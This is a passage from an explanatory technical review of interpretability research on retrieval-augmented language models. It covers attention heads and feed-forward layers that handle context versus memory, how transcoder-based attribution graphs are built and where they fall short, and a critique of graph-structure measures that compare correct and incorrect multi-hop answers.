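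The controls make it unlikely that disrupting arbitrary components at the same depth would have had the same effect. The experiment shows that the probability of supported text depends on the copying heads and knowledge FFNs. It does not show that they produce the unsupported text in an ordinary run, because Sun and colleagues measured only truthful responses, and amplifying a component's output tenfold pushes the model far from its normal operation. Their correction method, AARF, is a more direct test. It strengthens the copying heads and weakens the knowledge FFNs as the model generates text.

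Sun and colleagues also examined whether Llama 2 had missed the relevant text or lost its information afterwards. They divided each document into short passages and found the one that received the most attention while the model wrote an unsupported statement. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this passage contained the information that conflicted with the statement. They concluded that the model usually attends to the right text and loses the information during generation. They suggest that other heads may suppress the information the copying heads bring in, but they did not test this.

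The 77.5% figure is less reliable than it appears because the prompt for GPT-4o already described the error and gave a reason for it, which may have made a "yes" more likely. Attention to a stretch of text also shows only that a head could have moved information from it. The general finding is more credible than the figure because a different method led to a similar result.

### Separate circuits for context and memory

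Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the set of components, or circuit, that a model needs to answer from the context and the circuit it needs to answer from memory. They tested Vicuna 7B, Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions with altered passages. To find the context circuit, they used passages that, for example, placed the Space Needle in New York, so that a model answering "New York" must have used the passage. To find the memory circuit, they replaced "Seattle" in the passage with something implausible, such as a dash, so that the model would answer from memory.

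The researchers tested whether a component belonged to a circuit by running the model a second time with an unrelated passage and a corrupted question. They copied the component's activation from this run into the original one and kept the other components' activations at their original values. If the original answer became much less probable, the component mattered. Replacing the activations of about ten attention heads nearly eliminated an answer that came from the context. For answers from memory, the same effect took more than 30 heads, and feed-forward layers mattered more. The two circuits had few components in common.

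Llama 3 8B is an exception to this division. In Vicuna and Phi-3, feed-forward layers contributed little to answers from the context, but in Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layer 31 by itself scored 0.9 out of 1 in the *context* circuit. If the numbering starts at zero, as is usual, this is the model's last layer and may be necessary to prepare any answer. A large change in the prediction at this layer would then be poor evidence that the model used its memory.

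When the models answered from memory, some heads in the context circuit still attended strongly to the altered word in the passage. Basu and colleagues increased this attention without changing the prompt, and the models then gave the passage's answer to 92% of the questions. Replacing the outputs of the main feed-forward layers in the memory circuit with their averages had the same effect for 68%. The retrieved text was therefore available inside the models even when they didn't use it, as in most of the cases that Sun and colleagues examined. But a model that ignores a dash in the passage and answers "Seattle" is right to do so. The experiment shows how to switch a model from one source to the other, but not why it would ignore a sensible passage.

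### Heads that retrieve and heads that recall

Copying heads are defined by their weights, but some researchers instead look for heads that copy in practice. They hide a sentence with the answer to a question in a long, irrelevant text, ask the model the question, and record which heads attend to the answer's tokens as the model writes them. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found a small set of these retrieval heads and showed that masking them sharply reduced accuracy on long prompts, while masking other heads did not. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) counted an average of four retrieval heads in a 0.6-billion-parameter model at the end of pretraining, or 4.2% of the heads it examined, and seven after further training.

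This test finds only heads that copy word for word, so it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for instance when the model paraphrases a passage, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. This is a serious limitation for multi-hop questions, where the model may need a fact that never appears in its answer. The relevant heads can also change during an answer, so *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies the active heads anew at each token. Some heads even interfere with retrieval. In *SEAL* (2025), removing certain single heads from LongChat 7B raised or lowered accuracy at finding a number in a long text by about 20%, depending on the head.

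In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja et al. (2025) give the most detailed comparison of attention heads that read the prompt with heads that recall facts, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They first gave each model passages containing a false answer and measured how much each head contributed when the model repeated it. Then they asked questions without passages and measured each head's contribution to correct answers from memory. They ranked the heads by the difference between the two averages, and called the 100 at the passage end "in-context heads" and the 100 at the memory end "parametric heads".

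Removing these heads mostly confirmed the division. Without the in-context heads, the models answered far fewer questions correctly from passages, and without the parametric heads they did much worse from memory. Removing the parametric heads hardly affected answers from passages, and when a passage had been altered to contain a false answer, the models gave that answer slightly more often. The heads were identified using a single dataset, but removing them had similar effects on a second one. However, removing the in-context heads also harmed answers from memory, with no passages in the prompt.

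Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by a difference among the in-context heads. Some, which they call task heads, process the question, and the model needs them whether the answer comes from the passage or from its stored knowledge. Others, called retrieval heads, find the answer in the passage and copy it. Task heads contribute most in the middle layers and retrieval heads in later ones. *AttnComp* (2025) fits this order. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, certain middle-layer heads attend noticeably more to the sentences with the evidence before the model writes anything.

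A further experiment tested whether attention heads can supply stored facts. Kahardipraja and colleagues recorded the outputs of the parametric heads while a model processed a statement about one person, then added them to the computation for a question about someone else. The model then often answered with the first person's birthplace, occupation or other attribute. Mistral's answers scored 44 out of 100 for matching that attribute, compared with 13 when the outputs came from random heads. Gemma's scores were 35 and 7.

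This contradicts the simple picture that heads copy from the context and feed-forward layers supply stored facts, but it does not show where the facts are stored. An earlier feed-forward layer could have written the birthplace into the residual stream at the person's name, and the parametric head could then have moved it to the answer. Kahardipraja and colleagues left the interaction between heads and feed-forward layers for future work, so their results do not settle whether the head stores the birthplace or only moves it.

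The outputs of the retrieval heads indicate fairly reliably whether an answer was copied from the passage or recalled from memory. A simple classifier trained on these outputs distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. When a model was asked where "llama" comes from, the classifier attributed "Meta" to the passage and both "South America" and the incorrect answer "Africa" to memory, since it detects only the source of an answer and not whether the answer is correct.

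### When passage and memory disagree

Because heads and feed-forward layers add to the same residual stream, the model's preference between two candidate tokens is, apart from the final normalisation, a sum of their contributions:

$$\text{logit}(\text{James}) - \text{logit}(\text{Tim}) = \Big(x^0 + \sum_{\ell,h}\text{Attn}^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell}\text{FFN}^{\ell}\Big)\cdot(u_{\text{James}} - u_{\text{Tim}}),$$

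where $x^0$ is the vector that enters the first layer and $u_t$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. If the heads together favour "James" by 3 and the feed-forward layers favour "Tim" by 4, with nothing from $x^0$, "Tim" wins by 1 and is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as probable. A copied name can therefore reach the last layer and still lose. The sum also shows why component and source are different things: the heads' total includes facts that they recalled, and the feed-forward total includes their responses to the passage.

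Other studies support a rough division between the components that handle context and those that handle stored knowledge. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that, in models that read both images and text, attention pushes the output towards what the picture shows, while feed-forward layers reinforce what the model learned in training. A small group of heads in the upper layers determines which prevails. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that nearly all the small models it tested used different heads for tasks that need stored knowledge than for tasks about the context.

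The roles of individual heads are less stable. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found that heads favouring the context and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier work for dividing heads into these two kinds using narrow datasets. This need not conflict with Kahardipraja and colleagues' findings, because they removed up to 100 heads at a time, and a large group can have a steady average effect even when some of its heads switch roles.

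ReDeEP's account also explains only one direction of the conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes the opposite effect, in which the mere presence of a passage suppresses what a model knows. A model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* may fail to do so after reading an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. The paper cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that in over 60% of such cases, six models disregarded an answer they had learned. The paper attributes the effect to failing copying heads and overactive knowledge FFNs, but both would make the model rely more on its memory, so they cannot explain why a passage suppresses that memory.

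Which source the model follows also depends on how believable the passage is. The same paper cites an experiment in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, whereas crudely swapping one name can make a passage implausible. Basu et al. and Kahardipraja et al. both used passages with altered answers, because only a false answer shows which source the model used. The same components may behave differently when a correct passage agrees with the model's memory, or when the model has no stored answer. Tracing such cases requires a method that follows the contributions to a single answer through heads and feed-forward layers together.

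## How an attribution graph is built

Adding up the contributions of heads and feed-forward layers can show, for example, that feed-forward layer 20 raised the score of "Tim" relative to "James", but not why. The layer's output depends on a vector that earlier layers wrote. To build an attribution graph, a researcher splits that vector into contributions too, and works back layer by layer until only the tokens of the prompt are left.

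Feed-forward layers make this difficult. A head's output is easy to divide among its inputs once the attention weights are known, but feed-forward neurons are nonlinear, and many respond to several unrelated things. Circuit tracing therefore replaces these layers with networks that are easier to analyze. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) worked out the core of the method on small models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Circuit Tracing* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

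### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that researchers train to give the same output as a feed-forward layer for the same input. It has much the same form as the lookup table of keys and values described earlier:

$$\text{TC}(x) = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \qquad z_i = \text{ReLU}(x \cdot e_i + c_i).$$

Each $i$ is a feature. The encoder vector $e_i$ determines how strongly the feature activates, the function ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder vector $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the residual stream. The constants $b$ and $c_i$ are learned too. Training minimises

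$$\lVert \text{FFN}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The squared term penalises errors in the output, and the sum penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at any token. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse imitation. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average.

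Researchers hope that each sparse feature responds to one recognisable thing. Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that responds most to tokens such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which are mostly the endings of Polish surnames. They also examined 50 random transcoder features from a 410-million-parameter model and 50 features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an older tool that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features. Without knowing which tool each feature came from, they saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

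Transcoder features are about as readable as SAE features. Transcoders are preferable because they replace the feed-forward layer itself, which turns the direct link between an earlier and a later feature into a fixed number. An SAE rewrites the vector at one point in the model but leaves the feed-forward layers as they were.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. Models often amplify the same information over many layers, which appears as a long chain when each layer has its own transcoder. The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a seven-step chain made up only of Copenhagen features, which cross-layer features collapsed into the first layer. The average path from token to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer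 ones. Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but they may leave out steps that the original model actually performs.

### The replacement model

Researchers build a replacement model by swapping every feed-forward layer for its transcoder, but small errors add up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for an 18-layer research model on prompts where the original was at most 80% confident. The best one predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of these prompts, which is too few to rely on the replacement when explaining why the original gave a particular answer.

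They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record every attention weight, the number each normalisation step divides by, and the difference between each feed-forward layer's output and the transcoder's. In the local replacement model, they freeze attention and normalisation at the recorded values and add each difference back as a constant, so that it reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly.

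The match is exact by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

### Edges between features

After the freezing, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. Everything between one feature's output and another's input is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The direct contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is therefore

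$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $z_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's input rises for each unit of it. If both features are at the same token position, the weight through the residual stream is $d_s \cdot e_t$, which is the same for every prompt. If the source is at a passage token $j$ and the target at a later position $i$, a head has to carry the information, and the weight is

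$$w_{s \to t} = a_{i,j}\, (d_s W_{OV}) \cdot e_t .$$

Both formulas leave out the frozen normalisation. Information can also travel through several heads, so the full weight is the sum over all routes that don't pass through another feature. One backward pass gives all the edges into a target. These edges sum to the target's total input, apart from a constant. For an edge into an output token, that token's column of the unembedding matrix replaces $e_t$.

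Suppose a cast list in the prompt names James Canter and the model is about to write its answer. Feature A is active at "James" in the cast list, with an activation of 4. Feature B, at the last position, represents the role that McGraw plays. Feature C, at the same position but in a later layer, raises the score for "James". A head gives the cast-list token an attention weight of 0.5, and $(d_A W_{OV}) \cdot e_B$ is 1.2, so the weight from A to B is 0.6. With invented numbers for the rest, the edges are:

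| Target | From A | From B | From other sources | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | – | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| C | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

A contributes only 0.4 to C directly, but it also supplies most of B's activation, and the indirect path through B adds 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2. In total, A accounts for 1.6 of C's activation of 2.0, or 80%. Counting only direct edges would put its share at 20%. If C adds 2 to the score for "James" per unit of activation, it adds 4.0, of which 3.2 comes from the cast list.

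Setting A to zero lowers B to 0.6 and C to 0.4. C's drop of 1.6 matches the sum of the paths because B stays active. If the other sources had contributed −0.6 to B, removing A would switch B off and C would fall by only 1.3, although the paths would still add up to 1.6. The sum is therefore exact for the original run but only approximately predicts the effect of a change.

### Error nodes and pruning

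The constants that correct for the transcoders' errors appear in the graph as error nodes. These have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. If the "other sources" in the example are all error nodes, they account for 20% of C, contributing 0.1 directly and 0.3 through B.

The share in real graphs can be much larger. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with one transcoder per layer. The problem is worst for text that differs from the transcoder's training data. When they gave a model a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin. Retrieved documents full of tables or scanning errors may cause the same problem.

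Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering its target, which gives a matrix $M$ of shares. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence of each node on each other node:

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I .$$

In the example, A's influence on C is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, the same 80% as before. Pruning then keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a feature that lowers the answer's score can rank as high as one that raises it.

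The pruning threshold has a large effect on how many nodes remain. A graph for a made-up acronym had 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 55 at 0.8 and 27 at 0.7. Any statistic based on counting nodes or edges therefore depends on the pruning rule as well as the model. Guo and colleagues, whose graphs of RAG answers the next section discusses, do not describe a pruning rule or explain how they handle error nodes.

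### Labelling the features

To read a graph, researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most and group features with related meanings into "supernodes". In a graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a group of Texas features connects "Dallas" to "Austin". Texas is the bridge entity, although it does not appear in the prompt.

Annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the work for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, and merges groups with the same meaning. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

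The pipeline found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Patel and colleagues then found that doubling the activations of these groups raised the probability of the right answer, even on questions the model had first answered wrong, and that setting them to zero lowered it.

It's less clear that the labels are as good as human ones. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to the group. It was right 81% of the time when the pipeline had grouped the top 50 features, and 67% of the time for groups made by people. But the test may favour the pipeline, because it uses the same kind of machine-written descriptions that the pipeline builds its groups from. On arithmetic problems, the pipeline's labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. The pipeline also ignores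 where in the prompt a feature is active. This is a drawback for RAG, because a "Tim McGraw" feature in a passage and the same feature in the model's own previous sentence would look alike.

### Checking a graph against the model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to test whether it also holds for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement between the two models "mechanistic faithfulness", which is unrelated to whether an answer is faithful to the documents. They removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same small change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

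Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the experiments keep attention frozen and so the test of a direct edge nearly repeats the calculation that produced it. Only indirect effects, such as A's effect on C through B, can really contradict the graph. In their case studies, the researchers also tried several layer ranges for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, provide better evidence that graphs can identify features that affect a model's output. They gave Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The graphs contained features for "accountant" before the model had written either word. Switching such features off made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to predict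 "an", multiplying them by five made it much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen stopped the planning features from affecting other features, so much of their influence passed through the indirect paths in the graph. The interventions made almost no difference where the right word was "a".

All of these tests used short prompts, so they don't measure how accurate the graphs are with several thousand tokens of retrieved text. The errors would probably be at least as large.

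### Adding up contributions by token

Long prompts also make a graph of features unmanageable. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) allows 48 active features per layer and position in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. A 1,000-token prompt therefore has about 1.6 million active features before pruning.

Guo and colleagues therefore add up the contributions by token position. A node in their graphs stands for a token at a layer, and an edge combines all the contributions from the features at one node to the features at another:

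$$W_{(s,k) \to (t,\ell)} = \sum_{i \,\in\, (s,k)} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, (t,\ell)} A_{i \to j},$$

where $(s,k)$ contains the features active at token $s$ in layer $k$. The 1.6 million features in the example above become 34,000 nodes. This is how Guo and colleagues define the graph, but their account of how they build it speaks only of scores between tokens, so they may have merged the layers as well.

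The nodes now have the same meaning for every question. Each belongs to the question, a passage or the model's own output, so a program can compare thousands of graphs without anyone labelling a feature. It can also calculate statistics such as the length of the longest path. Summing the contributions between features doesn't save much computation, though, because they have to be calculated first.

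A token graph doesn't show which features carry the contribution from one token to another. The vector at "McGraw" in a passage may contain features for a singer, an actor, country music and the end of a name. An edge from there to the answer shows only their combined contribution. In the Dallas example, the Texas features would be merged into whatever token they were active at, since no token stands for Texas. A token graph therefore can't show whether a model has worked out an unnamed bridge entity, which is often what one wants to know about a multi-hop question. Contributions can also cancel. If one feature in the cast list adds 2.4 to B and another subtracts 2.4, the sum is zero, as if the two positions were not connected, unless the program adds up absolute values.

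Researchers can keep the features when the prompts are short enough. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, where Llama 3.1 8B solved logic and arithmetic problems without retrieved passages. Keeping the features let them later change individual ones they had identified in the graph.

### What frozen attention leaves out

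The method's most serious limit for retrieval is that it takes the attention weights as given. In the worked example, the graph shows what the head carried from the cast list, but not why the head gave "James" a weight of 0.5 instead of attending to a distractor.

Ameisen and colleagues give a simple example, the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt", which is what an induction head does. They also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph for its answer, "B", led back to a feature that marks the text after "(b)", but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. They write that in many such cases this limitation makes their graphs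 "essentially useless". Picking the right passage from among ten seems to be a similar problem.

Frozen attention can also make a graph show little flow from the question even when the answer depends on it. The question may affect the answer mainly by steering attention heads towards the right passage, and the graph has no edge for that effect. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the graph shows almost no influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acted through the attention patterns.

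In principle the attention weights can be traced as well. Before softmax, the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ depends on the score

$$(x_i W_Q) \cdot (x_j W_K),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices fixed in training. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, with one from each position. A pair might consist of "asks for a film role" at the question and "name of a role" in the cast list. With 100 features at each position there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, and the choice of passage may be spread over several heads. Ameisen and colleagues note that others have tried something like this with SAE features, and they list it among the most important directions for future work.

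Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though their inactivity sometimes explains the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, the cause may be that the "can't answer" features stayed off, which a graph of active features won't show. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. A RAG researcher could similarly compare a question with and without a passage to see whether one on the right topic switches the "can't answer" features off.

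### One token at a time

Each graph explains a single output token, given everything before it. The choice of token therefore matters when a model writes out its reasoning first, as Llama 3 did for *Country Strong*. A graph for the final "Tim" might lead back only to the model's own earlier sentence. But the model may have made the decisive mistake in that sentence, when it did not go on to name McGraw's role. Guo and colleagues do not state which token of the answer they trace.

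Longer prompts also require more computation. A full graph needs a backward pass for every active feature. Doubling the prompt's length roughly doubles the number of passes, and each pass takes at least about twice as long, so the total work grows roughly fourfold or more. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this work by tracing back from only the most influential nodes. Zhao and colleagues still consider their own method too computationally demanding for routine checking.

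The transcoders have to be trained once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an Nvidia H100 chip takes about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B. Many researchers therefore use published sets of transcoders, together with the open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present in *Circuit-Tracer*. Sets exist for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues released one for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

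Guo and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the predecessor of Llama 3.1, and don't say where their transcoders came from. If they used a set trained on Llama 3.1, the reconstruction errors would probably be larger than usual. Outsiders can't build these graphs for the commercial models behind many RAG products, because the method needs access to the weights.

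## How the graphs of correct and incorrect answers differ

Guo and colleagues built token graphs for 3,000 answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and an LLM judge labelled the answers. The graphs of correct answers tended to have longer paths and more connections, and they centred less on a single node. Guo and colleagues conclude that correct answers come from deeper and better-integrated reasoning. Their measurements support a weaker conclusion, because most of the measures are correlated and several depend on the size of the graph.

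### Six measures of a graph

The longest path is the number of steps in the longest route that follows the direction of the edges. Guo and colleagues take a long one as a sign of multi-step reasoning. Average degree is the number of edges that enter or leave a typical node. Since every edge has two ends, a graph with $|V|$ nodes and $|E|$ edges has

$$\text{AvgDeg} = \frac{2|E|}{|V|}.$$

Density is the number of edges as a share of all the edges the graph could have:

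$$\text{Dens} = \frac{|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}.$$

Two further measures are the share of all triads (sets of three nodes) that are disconnected and the share that are branch triads. A disconnected triad has no edges. In a branch triad, two nodes point to the third and have no edge between them. Guo and colleagues don't state the last condition, but it is part of the usual classification, which assigns each triad to a single type.

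The last measure is the maximum PageRank, which is the highest PageRank score of any node in the graph. PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes point to it. The scores in a graph add up to 1, so the maximum shows how strongly the graph centres on one node.

An invented graph for the *Country Strong* question has five nodes: the word "play" in the question (Q), "McGraw" in a passage about the song (P1), "Canter" in the cast list (P2), "McGraw" in the model's own sentence (S), and the final answer (A). Its four edges are Q→S, P1→S, S→A and P2→A.

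The longest path has two steps, for instance Q→S→A. The average degree is 2 × 4 / 5 = 1.6, and the density is 4/20 = 0.2. Five nodes form ten triads. Two are disconnected, {Q, P1, P2} and {Q, P1, A}. Two are branch triads, because Q and P1 both point to S, and S and P2 both point to A. With PageRank's usual damping factor of 0.85, the answer has the highest score, 0.42.

The table also shows what happens after two small changes. One adds an edge from the question to the answer, and the other adds a distractor token that points to S.

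| Measure | Original graph | Extra edge Q→A | Extra distractor token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest path | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average degree | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Density | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Disconnected triads | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Branch triads | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Maximum PageRank | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

### What the comparison found

Guo and colleagues report that, on all three question sets, the graphs of right answers had longer longest paths, higher average degree, higher density and more branch triads than the graphs of wrong answers. They also had fewer disconnected triads and a lower maximum PageRank. The researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen-3 8B, another small open model, and report the same conclusions.

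It's hard to tell how large the differences are. Guo and colleagues show the measures on radar charts, which require rescaling to fit such different quantities together, and they report no significance tests. With 500 answers in each group, a small difference in averages could be statistically reliable even if most right and wrong answers had similar graphs.

The finding about branch triads is also confusing because Guo and colleagues define the pattern one way and interpret it the opposite way. They define it as two nodes pointing to a third, so it counts places where information merges. But they interpret the result to mean that intermediate states in right answers more often distribute information to several later components. The two patterns differ in the example, which has two merging triads and no spreading ones because every node has at most one outgoing edge. If the definition matches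 what the program counted, right answers involve more merging, and this measure doesn't support the claim about spreading.

The longest path is also a fragile measure of depth. A single chain of weak edges can determine it, so it depends on where the researchers set the pruning threshold. A long path also doesn't necessarily correspond to several steps of reasoning. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of Copenhagen features that had seven steps but only amplified the same information.

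### One difference or six

The formulas for average degree and density both count edges, and combining them gives

$$\text{Dens} = \frac{\text{AvgDeg}}{2(|V|-1)}.$$

For graphs with the same number of nodes, density and average degree differ only by a constant factor. If the graphs vary in size, density also depends on the number of nodes. At an average degree of 4, a graph of 100 nodes has a density of about 0.020, and a graph of 200 nodes has a density of about 0.010.

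The share of disconnected triads also largely follows from density. If each pair of nodes has an edge with probability $p$, independently of the other pairs, the expected share is $(1-p)^3$. In the original example graph, four of the ten pairs have an edge, so $p$ is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.216, close to the actual 0.2. For a graph with 1,000 nodes, it gives 97.0% at an average degree of 10 and 96.4% at an average degree of 12. Guo and colleagues interpret disconnected triads as a sign that neighbouring nodes fail to interact, but the measure covers every set of three nodes, however far apart they are. Most tokens in a long prompt have little to do with each other, whether the answer is right or wrong.

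Under the same assumption, and with all edges running forward through the computation, the expected share of branch triads is $p^2(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ until two thirds of all pairs have an edge. An extra edge also can't shorten the longest path. So if the graphs of right answers simply had more edges between the same number of nodes, one would expect five of the six differences that Guo and colleagues found. Only the lower maximum PageRank would need a separate explanation, since the extra edge in the table slightly raised it.

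The measures could still carry some separate information in real graphs, which are not random. However, Faust (2007) found that in social networks, too, density, the distribution of degrees and the patterns between pairs of nodes largely account for the patterns among groups of three. To show that the measures do carry separate information in attribution graphs, a researcher would have to compare those graphs with random ones that have the same number of nodes and the same degrees.

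Graph size could also produce some of the differences. Adding one distractor token to the example lowered the density and nearly doubled the share of disconnected triads, although the rest of the graph stayed the same. It also lowered the maximum PageRank, since the scores must add up to 1 across more nodes. *Empirical Reference Distributions for Networks of Different Size* (2015) points out that many common network statistics seem to account for size already, so researchers may assume they can compare networks of different sizes. Guo and colleagues don't report the sizes of their graphs or any control for size.

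The amount of text retrieved for each question was fixed, which limits how much the prompts can vary in length, but the written reasoning can still vary. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that incorrect chains of reasoning are typically longer than correct ones. That may not hold for RAG, where a wrong answer can also be a short statement that the passages lack the information.

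Graphs of equally long texts can differ in size because the number of active features varies. Zhao and colleagues found that this number differed between right and wrong steps when Llama 3.1 8B solved school mathematics problems. It also varies with vocabulary. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 49.4 active features per layer for rare tokens and 35.4 for common ones in Gemma 3 4B, a model that reads images and text. A question full of unusual names might therefore have a larger feature graph than an easier question. Adding up features by token would remove this effect only if the pruning did not depend on how many features were active.

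A fairer test would pair each wrong answer with a right one whose graph has the same number of nodes and edges. If the wrong answers still had shorter paths and a more dominant central node, that would be much stronger evidence that the reasoning differs.

### Missing evidence and harder questions

Even if the graphs do differ in structure, the cause may be something other than how the model uses evidence. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the passages contained the evidence, so some of the wrong answers among the 3,000 may be retrieval failures. When Wei and colleagues tested an agent on MuSiQue, evidence was missing for most of its wrong answers, though the share could be quite different here.

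If the cast list is missing from the prompt, no information can flow from it to the answer, and the graph will probably have fewer connections between relevant tokens. In that case, the six measures would partly distinguish prompts with the evidence from prompts without it. The measures would still be useful for detecting errors, but they wouldn't explain why a model fails when it has the evidence.

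The right and wrong answers also belong to different questions, and Guo and colleagues don't report matching the two groups by the number of hops. Four-hop questions are probably more common among the wrong answers, so part of the difference between the graphs may come from the questions. To rule this out, researchers could sample several answers to the same question with the same passages and compare the right ones with the wrong ones. They couldn't use greedy decoding, because it produces the same answer every time.

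### Other comparisons of right and wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues provide better statistical evidence that structure differs, though for reasoning without retrieved documents. On the school mathematics problems, five properties of the graphs, including density and the total number of active features, differed between right and wrong steps with p < 0.001 and medium to large effects. But when the researchers reduced all the graph properties to two dimensions, the two groups overlapped heavily, with the wrong steps lying inside the wider region covered by the right ones. Measures of the graph's shape, such as density and path length, were less useful for spotting errors in arithmetic than the strength and influence of individual features.

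Damianos and colleagues found much smaller differences. They compared graphs for 150 answers that Gemma 3 4B gave to questions about images from the HaloQuest benchmark. GPT-5 helped label 50 of the answers as correct and 100 as hallucinated. The researchers measured the average length of paths, the number of layers they cross, and how many tokens separate their ends. They also measured how evenly activity is spread over features (contribution entropy) and the strongest feature's share of that activity.

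| Measure | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers | Significant at p < 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path depth | 3.138 | 3.129 | No |
| Layers crossed | 32.30 | 32.34 | No |
| Distance between tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 | Yes |
| Contribution entropy | 3.748 | 3.705 | Yes |
| Share of strongest feature | 5.0% | 5.3% | Yes |

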